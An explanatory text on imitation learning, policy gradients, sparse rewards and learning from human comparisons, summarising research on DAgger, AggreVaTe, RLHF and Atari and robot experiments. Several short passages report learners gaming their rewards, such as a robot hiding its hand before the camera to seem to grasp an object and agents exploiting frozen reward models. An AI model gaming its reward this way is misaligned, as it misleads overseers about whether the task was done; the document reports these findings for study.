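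up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is 131 at 100 steps and more than 17,000 at 200.

The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how the machine responds. For example, two cars may have different steering, each with an expert who keeps it steady but whose habits would make the other car swerve more and more. If the recordings don't show which car the learner has, it may copy the wrong expert's habits. Doing nothing would keep either car steady, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

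The result covers any way of training on recordings, as long as the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds the same kind of randomness in every state. More complicated policies can be exceptions. But if the system may be unstable when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand, the result holds in the worst case for every policy trained on the expert's recordings. These tasks are constructed, however, and losses did not grow with the horizon for the walking figure that Foster and colleagues used, which also has continuous actions.

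One way to manage without such an expert is *action chunking*, in which a policy observes the state once, chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that with long enough chunks in a stable system, the learner's error stays within a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its errors, but a stable system damps them between observations. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, success rose sharply when the robot carried out longer chunks. Predicting long sequences without carrying them out made much less difference. The arm was stable because a fast low-level controller moved it to each position the policy chose. On a simulated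 running robot without such a controller, chunking failed badly.

Another approach is to keep using the recordings while the machine runs. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that looks up the recorded states closest to the current one. For each of them, a network predicts an action based on what the expert did there and how the two states differ, and the policy combines the predictions. This makes the policy's behaviour change more smoothly between recorded states. It improved on ordinary cloning by 15% to 46% across simulated control and manipulation tasks, with no extra data, but it still can't find a recovery unlike anything in the recordings.

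### Disturbing the expert

The expert can show recoveries without labelling the learner's states if something keeps pushing the machine off course during the demonstration. In *noise injection*, the program adds a random amount to each action before the machine carries it out. If the driver steers 2 degrees to the left, the car may turn 5. When the car drifts, the driver brings it back, and the program records the driver's intended action at every step. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had the same purpose, but a formula supplied those corrections, whereas in noise injection they come from a driver whose steering still controls the car.

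Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of such recordings can keep the learner's error from growing exponentially, even in a system that is unstable when left alone. This requires that the expert can steady the machine and that both the machine's response and the policies are smooth. The error is then at most proportional to T times the training error. The noise enters through the controls, as the learner's own mistakes do, so it causes the largest deviations in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest. It therefore needn't push the machine in every direction.

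When Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, strong noise ruined the learner's performance. They also recommend including some undisturbed drives, because noise can shift the whole route away from the one the expert would normally take. On the simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, because poor early policies could lead DAgger to collect unhelpful states. The experts were trained networks, so these tests didn't measure how well people cope with constant disturbances. Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

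The amount of noise can also be adjusted as the learner improves. *DART* (Laskey, 2017) sets the noise to approximate the trained policy's error. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), the program draws the noise from a bell curve centred on zero and adjusts the curve's width over several rounds of demonstrations. The expert therefore practises recovering from errors about as large as the learner's, but the learner never takes control during data collection. On a task of grasping objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than cloning on average. Performance during data collection also matters if the machine breaks when it falls. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbed expert lost only 5% of its usual reward while collecting data, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert.

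### Trials in place of questions

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recordings, but the learner practises in the environment. It can be set up as a game between two players. One picks the reward that makes the expert look best compared with the learner, and the other improves the learner's policy under that reward:

minimise over policies [ maximum over rewards r of J_r(expert) − J_r(learner) ].

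J_r is the expected total reward under reward function r. If the maximum falls to zero and the true reward function is among the candidates, the learner's expected true reward is at least as high as the expert's, even though nobody wrote that function down.

In *adversarial imitation*, a network called the discriminator plays the first role. It sees state-action pairs from both drivers and estimates the probability that each pair came from the expert. With equal amounts of data from each, the best possible estimate is

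D(s, a) = d_expert(s, a) / [d_expert(s, a) + d_learner(s, a)],

where each d is the share of a driver's steps spent in state s taking action a. Take the car that spends 60% of its time in the lane and 40% on the shoulder, and ignore differences between states within the lane. There D is 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625, and on the shoulder it is 0. A reward that rises with D tells the learner to leave the shoulder, but it still has to find out how by trial. Once both drivers visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, D is 0.5 everywhere and the learner has nothing left to gain.

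The learner needs this practice, because Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner makes no new attempts. Even with a perfect reward, the learner would need to practice, because the reward identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which a learner that knows the exact reward and can question the expert may still need a number of attempts proportional to the number of states.

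These methods therefore replace the expert's time with trials, which brings back much of the burden of reinforcement learning. Li and Zhang left them out of their cost comparison for this reason. The methods make sense when a simulator is available and the expert is not. They also give the learner no incentive to surpass the expert, since they train it to match the expert's behaviour.

### When recordings are enough

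With a fixed set of actions, recordings are enough if the expert acts consistently, one shared set of parameters can reproduce the expert's choices, and there are enough recordings to cover the situations that matter. An engineer can test this by holding some recorded drives out of training and counting how many contain any disagreement between the learner and the expert. A low error rate per step is weaker evidence, because a few scattered errors can affect many drives.

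With continuous actions, a small average error on those drives doesn't guarantee that the learner will perform well. If the machine is stable by itself, long enough chunks of actions can keep errors from growing. Otherwise the recordings should cover the area around the expert's usual route, through either deliberate noise or natural differences between drives. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning can then succeed even on an unstable machine, provided the expert's control is smooth and stabilizes it. An engineer who knows exactly how the machine responds can instead consider only policies that keep it stable, though searching for one may take a great deal of computing.

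Language models meet only some of these conditions. They choose from a fixed vocabulary with one set of parameters, but their teachers usually generate text partly at random, and a small student may not be able to reproduce a large teacher's probabilities. This is one reason distillation on the student's own text can help.

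## What does reinforcement learning need besides a reward?

A car can learn to steer from a program that only scores its drives, even if nobody who worked on the program knows the right steering angle. The learner improves by working out which of its actions tend to come with high scores. The basic way to do this is the *policy gradient*, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 in the REINFORCE algorithm.

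### How a score alone can improve a policy

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Let τ be one complete attempt, with its states s_1, s_2, … and actions a_1, a_2, … up to step T. The probability of this attempt depends on the starting state, the policy's choices and the way the environment responds:

P_θ(τ) = p(s_1) × Π π_θ(a_t|s_t) × p(s_(t+1)|s_t, a_t), multiplied over all steps t.

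If R(τ) is the attempt's total reward, the expected reward is J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) × R(τ), summed over every possible attempt. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Nobody can add up all possible attempts, but the score-function identity, ∇P = P × ∇log P, turns the sum into an average over attempts that the learner makes:

∇J = Σ P_θ(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log P_θ(τ) = average of R(τ) × ∇log P_θ(τ).

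The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The terms for the starting state and the environment don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

∇J = average of [ R(τ) × Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ], summed over all steps t.

To compute the bracket, the learner needs only the states it met, the actions it took, its own probabilities for those actions and the total reward. The formula includes neither the right action nor a model of how the car responds. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares this formula with the one for supervised training. Both add up the log-probabilities of actions, but supervised training takes the actions from somebody else's answers and weights them equally, while reinforcement learning takes them from the learner's own answers and uses the reward to weight them.

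Suppose a car comes to a fork where the left road gives a reward of 1 and the right road 0.4. A single parameter θ sets the probability of going left, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for left and −p for right. With a step size of 1, each attempt changes θ by the reward times this gradient. Going left changes θ by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to 0.62. Going right changes θ by 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, and p falls to 0.45, even though left is better. On average θ still rises by 0.15, because the left road has the larger reward.

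Subtracting a typical reward, called a *baseline*, removes much of this noise. The average reward here is 0.7, so going left now changes θ by (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.15, and going right changes it by (0.4 − 0.7) × (−0.5) = 0.15. Either attempt makes left more likely. The average change stays the same, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Many language-model systems have the model answer the same question several times and use the average reward of those answers as the baseline.

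With enough attempts, the learner can estimate the gradient to any desired accuracy. It may still end up with a mediocre policy that no small change improves, and it gets no information about actions it never tries.

### Twenty forks and one reward

Now suppose the road has 20 forks in a row. Only one sequence of turns leads to the destination and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. A learner that turns at random succeeds about once in 2^20 attempts, or roughly one in a million. At ten seconds per drive, the first success takes 121 days on average, whereas a single demonstration would show the learner all 20 turns. The policy gradient is no faster than random turning at first, because R is 0 after every failure, so the update is also 0.

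If every sequence is equally likely to be the right one, no method can do much better with this reward. Each failure rules out only one sequence, so even a search that never repeats itself needs about half a million attempts on average. But if the final score counted the correct turns, the learner could change one turn at a time and would know the whole route after about 20 attempts. Extra reward for partial progress is called *reward shaping*. Prior knowledge also helps. A learner that already picks the right turn 90% of the time at each fork needs about eight attempts on average to complete the route, while one that picks it 70% of the time needs about 1,250.

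The example also overstates the advantage of a demonstration, because it leaves out how the expert learned the route. If nobody has ever reached the destination, someone still has to search for a route.

### How much information is in a score

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the average per attempt is

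H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p).

A success-or-failure reward carries an average of 1 bit per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.00002 for the random driver at the 20 forks. An expert label carries up to log2(A) bits, where A is the number of possible actions. The limit is 1 bit at a fork, 3.2 bits for nine joystick positions and about 17 bits for a language model with 100,000 tokens. A label that the learner could have guessed carries less.

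The philosopher Toby Ord applied this comparison to language models in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of that training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or a fail, so it receives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens. Reinforcement learning would then provide between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

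These are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and Ord warns that they don't measure how useful the information is. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

Experiments support both the low count and the warning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the full 8-billion-parameter model.

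Morris and colleagues went much further and trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 parameters produced about two thirds of that gain. On a test of school word problems, training 13 parameters reached 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training. The improvement over the untrained model is unclear because Morris and colleagues give its score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in their results table.

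Morris and colleagues argue that the reward separates what matters from what doesn't. Over many attempts, the features of an answer that lead to success go together with high reward, and the rest cancel out. Nothing in a written solution separates the decisive step from the author's choice of words, so a model trained on it has to learn both. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, makes the same argument. It adds that a few relevant bits are enough when the model is already close to the rewarded behaviour, but could never teach it a language from scratch. The 13 parameters fit this view, since 26 bytes are too few to store mathematics. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems.

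### A teacher who says what each action would cost

Feedback can also fall between a bare score and a label, as when a teacher says how bad the consequences of each possible action would be. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced a method that uses this feedback, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), to correct a flaw in DAgger. DAgger treats minor and disastrous mistakes equally, so it could in principle teach a car to drive off a cliff, because after the fall the expert's only label is "straight on", which is very easy to imitate.

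AggreVaTe collects its data as follows:

1. The current policy drives up to a randomly chosen step t.
2. The program tries some action a in the state it has reached.
3. The expert takes over and drives to the end, and the program records the total cost from step t onwards. This is Q(s, a), the quantity that defined the recovery cost.
4. The program adds the result to all earlier data and trains a new policy to choose actions with low expected cost.

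Suppose the car is on the shoulder at step 60. The records may show that steering eight degrees to the right and then letting the expert drive costs 2, going straight costs 5 and turning left into a hedge costs 41. DAgger's label would be "eight degrees to the right", with no hint that one mistake is far worse than the other. With the costs, a learner that can't avoid all errors can choose the cheap ones. The guarantee reflects this:

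J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T × (ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that shrinks with more rounds.

ε_class is how much higher the average cost of the best policy the learner could choose is, on the collected states, than that of always taking the lowest-cost action. The average regret, ε_regret, shrinks to zero with a no-regret method. The recovery cost u no longer appears as a separate factor, because ε_class already measures errors by their cost.

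*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that AggreVaTe becomes DAgger when the cost of an action is defined as its distance from the expert's action. With the task's real costs, the learner can outperform a flawed expert. For example, it will choose five degrees over the expert's eight if five has a lower cost.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to neural networks and proved how much such a teacher can help. Its example is a tree of left and right turns like the 20 forks, except that every endpoint has its own random cost. For a tree with S states, any method that learns from rewards alone has a total extra cost over N attempts, compared with always taking the best route, that is at least proportional to √(S × N). If the learner can ask for exact costs, the total is at most proportional to ln S. When the expert's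 costs show that left is better at the first fork, the learner can ignore the entire right half of the tree. Each further fork halves what remains, so 20 forks take about 20 attempts, although the tree has about two million states. A plain label from a perfect expert would do the same here. If the teacher gives only noisy estimates that are right on average, the extra cost still depends on powers of ln S instead of √S.

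For tasks in general, Sun and colleagues find an advantage of roughly √(T × A × S), where A is the number of actions. This is weaker evidence because it compares the best known guarantees for each approach and doesn't show that every reward-only method must do that much worse.

In the AggreVaTeD experiments on Acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that has to swing itself upright, a freshly initialised network almost never reached the goal within 200 steps, and the reward-only methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. AggreVaTeD's learner outperformed its expert by 5.8% on this task and by 25% on balancing a pole. The experts were trained networks that could provide the cost of every action directly.

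Most experts can't do that, so each estimate may require a whole drive. A 100-step drive gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. The costs can also mislead a weak learner, since they are estimated with the expert doing the rest of the driving. Suppose a short road runs along a cliff and a longer one is safe. An expert who can handle the cliff road reports a low cost for taking it, so the learner takes it too and eventually falls off.

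### Somewhere to practise, and a way back

Ross and Bagnell's answer to the cliff road is to swap the roles. In their second method, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), the program starts the learner in a state that a good policy would visit, tries an action there and lets the learner finish the attempt. The costs now describe what the learner can actually do, and no expert has to name an action or take the wheel. But somebody has to supply good starting states. For any policy π′ that the learner could choose, the long-run guarantee is

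J(learner) ≤ J(π′) + T × Q_max × D,

where Q_max is the highest possible cost of finishing an attempt and D measures how far the starting states differ from those that π′ visits. For the 100-step car, T × Q_max can be 10,000, so the guarantee is empty unless D is below 0.01.

Such starting states can make the route with 20 forks much easier to learn. If someone places the car just before the last fork of the winning route, the learner needs at most two attempts to find the right turn. It can then start one fork earlier and use what it has learned, and so on back to the beginning. Learning the whole route this way takes at most 40 attempts instead of a million, with the same pass-or-fail reward. The person placing the car has to know where the route runs, but doesn't need to know how to drive it.

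Placing the car like this is a reset to a chosen state. For a language model working on a mathematics problem, such resets take almost no work, because the program only has to give it the question again, or the question and the first half of an old answer. This makes it easy to collect 32 attempts at the same problem. On a real road, no two drives begin in quite the same way. The learner also needs a place where its failures do no harm, because it has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

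A recent robotics experiment illustrates how many trials reinforcement learning can take. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms to pick up and place objects, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each training run covered eight to ten tasks and took an average of 23.1 million decisions, each of which set five movements. A single real arm making 20 movements a second would need 67 days without a break. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each attempt. If every attempt lasted the full 240 decisions, there would be about 96,000 resets, which would take 800 hours at 30 seconds each. The simulator ran 64 copies of the scene at once, reset them automatically and checked whether each attempt had succeeded.

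### A starting policy that sometimes succeeds

All these trials are useless if the learner never succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every answer in every group scored zero. The model was supposed to learn from the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average, but that difference was always zero.

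*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reproduces this problem with a small puzzle. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With three branches of three points each, the model solved about 20% of the puzzles before training, and all four reinforcement learning methods in the study taught it to solve the rest. With ten branches of ten points, it never succeeded, and all four methods failed. Two of the methods were meant to help when success is rare. They score each step of an answer by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so when no attempt succeeds, every step scores zero.

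How often a model has to succeed depends on how many attempts its developers can afford. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the useful range well above 1% and treats pretraining as a way of getting there. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical version. They define the *coverage* of a starting model π_ref by the largest value of

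π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all questions x and answers y, where π* is the best policy that stays reasonably close to the starting model. This is roughly the number of answers the starting model has to write before a good one turns up by chance. For the driver who picks the right turn 90% of the time, it is about 8, and for the random driver it is about a million.

For a simple class of models, Foster and colleagues prove that a method must generate a number of answers at least proportional to this ratio, up to a ceiling set by how far the model may move from its starting point. The number that must be scored can be much smaller, because a clever method can skip uninformative answers. That matters if scoring requires a person or a slow proof checker. But this saving depends on known features that link the rewards of different answers. The 20 forks have no such features, so the learner has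 to test the sequences themselves.

Pretraining raises the success rate through imitation on a very large scale, as the model learns to predict what people wrote. Developers often then add *mid-training* on text that resembles the behaviour they want to reward. According to the 2026 essay on information inefficiency, older game-playing systems needed much more practice than language models because they had to learn everything from the reward.

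Cloned demonstrations can do the same for a particular task. Kingetsu and colleagues tested a robot policy on 57 altered versions of tasks it had been trained on, such as picking up a different bowl. It failed all 50 test attempts on each of 27 versions. Reinforcement learning from this policy raised its success rate above zero on 10 of these but left it at zero on the other 17. (A policy that fails 50 times may still succeed once in a thousand attempts, and a long training run will sometimes include such a success.) When the policy first cloned 50 demonstrations per task and then had the same number of reinforcement learning trials as before, it learned all 27, and its average success rate rose to about 97%.

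A scripted program, not a person, produced these demonstrations, using the exact position of every object in the simulator. A language model revised the script after failures, and without these revisions the program found no solution for 12 of the 57 tasks. The reward was still necessary because the demonstrations were clumsy. On the original tasks, a policy cloned from the program's demonstrations succeeded 56.7% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.0%. A policy cloned from 50 human demonstrations per task reached 97.7%, and reinforcement learning did not improve it.

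An earlier test by Sun and colleagues showed the value of a cloned start. A network had to work out the structure of handwritten algebra. Random guessing got about 15% of the links between symbols right, reinforcement learning from scratch 26%, cloning 81%, and cloning followed by reinforcement learning 83%. AggreVaTeD, which learns from the teacher's costs, reached 92%, so in this test those costs improved on cloning much more than the reward did.

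If demonstrations aren't available, easier tasks may provide the first successes. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model on an equal mix of ten-branch puzzles and easier ones with five branches of five points, and it learned to solve the ten-branch puzzles with the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. When the easier puzzles instead had two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess, and when they had five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither habit helped on the ten-branch puzzles, so choosing the easier tasks required some idea of which skill the model was missing.

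## How can human comparisons take the place of a reward?

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward. Few people could define a backflip in terms of a robot's joint angles and speeds, though almost anyone can recognise one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward formula that researchers wrote in two hours to teach a simulated one-legged robot to backflip. The formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height and other measurements. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from a person who only compared pairs of video clips. The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

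The second robot used the method of Christiano and colleagues. Earlier researchers had also trained learners on human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks and often with comparisons of whole attempts. Researchers later used the same approach to train language models, as in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Lambert calls preference data the engine of this kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

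### From two clips to a reward

The learner begins with a random policy. Three processes then run at the same time:

1. The learner acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning changes its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the learner's attempts, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

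The third process needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Let R_A and R_B be the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, gives the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

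Suppose two clips of the car last 15 steps each, and the model currently predicts a reward of 0.2 for a step in the lane and −0.1 for a step on the shoulder. In clip A the car stays in its lane, so R_A = 15 × 0.2 = 3. In clip B it spends the last five steps on the shoulder, so R_B = 10 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Then

P(A preferred) = e³ / (e³ + e^1.5) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 4.5) ≈ 0.82.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. It is 0.20 if the person picks A, 1.70 if the person picks B, and the average of the two for a tie. The ten lane steps that both clips contain cancel out, so R_A − R_B is five times the difference in reward between a lane step and a shoulder step. If the person picks A, training makes that difference larger.

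Adding 1 to the reward of every step would add 15 to both totals and leave the probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, and the program shifts and rescales the predicted rewards before the learner trains on them.

People also sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.79. It also keeps every probability at or above 0.05, so a single mistake can't produce a loss above 3.

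To choose the pairs, the program trains three reward models on different samples of the person's answers. It then draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person the ones the models disagree on most. Disagreement is only a rough guide to which answers would be useful, and on some tasks this method worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure the result. In the Atari games, they blacked out the on-screen score. They also let an attempt continue after a robot fell over, because ending it could have given the learner a hint. For comparison, they used a program as an ideal judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

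Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. With 700 human answers per task, the learners did nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the ideal judge. With 1,400 answers from the ideal judge, the learners did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the learner gets useful feedback earlier.

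On the four-legged robot, people did better than the ideal judge, partly because of their instructions. They were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be useful guidance. Each human result also comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the ideal judge, learners did almost as well on BeamRider and Pong as with the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. People gave 5,500 answers per game. On most games, their answers worked as well as the same number from the ideal judge or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer answers from the ideal judge. The gap may be due to human mistakes, disagreements between contractors, or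 the contractors' irregular hours, which may have concentrated their answers on a few stages of training.

In the video game Qbert, the learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a learner that the same algorithm trained on the true score. A learner that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from, but people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

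Finally, the researchers taught three behaviours that had no reward, and gave the answers themselves. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 answers. In Enduro, a learner stayed level with the other cars after about 1,300 answers, although changes in the background confused it. This evidence is weaker than for the other tasks because the only test was to watch the result.

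### Why feedback on under 1% of the steps was enough

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. The 5,500 comparisons covered two clips each, and each clip had 25 steps, so people saw at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

The reward model scored the steps that people did not judge, so each judged step provided a reward for about 180 steps of training. This works if the reward model gives sensible scores to states that resemble those in the clips.

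The reward model's scores don't have to be exact. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined a reward model for Enduro, a game where driving faster continuously earns more points. The model couldn't distinguish many pairs of clips with nearly equal scores, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the learner played well using its rewards.

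The person also needs only to define the goal, and the learner works out how to reach it. Teaching the simulated robot to do a backflip took less than an hour of human time, but according to OpenAI the robot practised for about 70 hours in the simulator, which ran much faster than real time.

To learn more from each answer, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of single frames. In a test on the robot tasks with the ideal judge, single frames would have needed many more comparisons to give the same result. People took a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. Even with an ideal judge, a reward model for the robot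 tasks learned much better from comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of human comparisons further would have saved little money.

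### Is judging easier than doing?

Judging a task may require less skill than demonstrating it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a sports coach, who can help an athlete improve without being able to perform at the athlete's level. It cites a study of an Atari bowling game in which people signalled approval or disapproval while the learner played, and the learners ended up better than their trainers. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the expert who recorded the Enduro demonstrations averaged 641 points, which a perfect imitator would only have matched. Learners trained on comparisons scored higher in every condition, including those with human judges.

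But a judge still has to understand the task. Christiano's contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Judges may also want something different from what the task rewards. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of traps, people penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the learner became passive. People also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. These mistakes did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

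Sometimes the judge can't see what happened. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

The case for using human comparisons is strongest when the machine's body is unlike a human's. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that people find it hard to control such a body or to say whether any single action was good. They can more easily compare the outcomes of two whole movements, but they can judge only what the video shows. The original rewards for Christiano's robots penalized large forces at the joints, and the researchers removed this penalty because nobody can see those forces in a clip. On a real robot, the forces might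 matter because they can wear out the motors.

A real robot has to carry out both the good movement and the bad one before people can compare them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used simulated clips in a study of a robot arm because running arbitrary movements on the real arm would have been unsafe. A safety filter would have blocked the unsafe movements, but then people would have seen only acceptable behaviour. Reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

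Another argument for judging is that the answers can be reused within a training run, because they remain in the reward model. This is how the learner can take 180 steps for each step judged. To test whether a finished reward model can train another learner, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new learners from scratch. The new learners never did significantly better than those that had received fresh answers throughout. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they found ways to get a high predicted reward while their real score fell.

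A comparison also carries little information, at most 1 bit, like a pass-or-fail result. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, 750 answers an hour, a judge supplies at most 750 bits an hour. Someone who demonstrates an Atari game chooses among 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, or up to 225,000 bits an hour, though the real difference is smaller because much of what a player does is predictable. A judge gives the same answer whether two clips have rewards of 10 and 11 or 10 and 100, so a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is. If rewards are rare, most pairs of clips are tied.

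A judge can also choose only among things the learner has done, so comparisons can run into the same zero-reward problem as a programmed reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, learners made no progress from comparisons alone. Human judges tried to help by preferring clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but their answers trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

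### Demonstrations and comparisons side by side

A few demonstrations can get a learner past this obstacle. Ibarz and colleagues tested demonstrations combined with comparisons on nine Atari games. An expert game tester recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. The learner first cloned these recordings and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours to judge. In most runs, the ideal judge gave the answers. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat cloning alone in seven of the nine games.

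Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, a learner with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, helped significantly. In Enduro, however, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert wasn't very good at the game. The time saved also doesn't account for the practice the game tester needed to become an expert.

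Robots allow a more economical version if engineers can list in advance what matters. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. For a car, these are its position in the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars. Only the weights are unknown. Their method, DemPref, works in two stages:

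1. The program starts with all possible weightings equally likely. After a demonstration, it raises the probability of each weighting in proportion to exp(β × the demonstration's reward under that weighting), where β reflects how good a demonstrator the person is.
2. It then generates pairs of movements for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible. The person's answers update the probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula.

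The demonstration narrows the search to roughly the right weights, and the comparisons make them more exact. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

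Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. With one system they gave five demonstrations, steering the arm with a keyboard. With the other they gave one demonstration the same way and answered 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had picked these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both systems, which means that four extra demonstrations helped about as much as 15 comparisons for that teacher.

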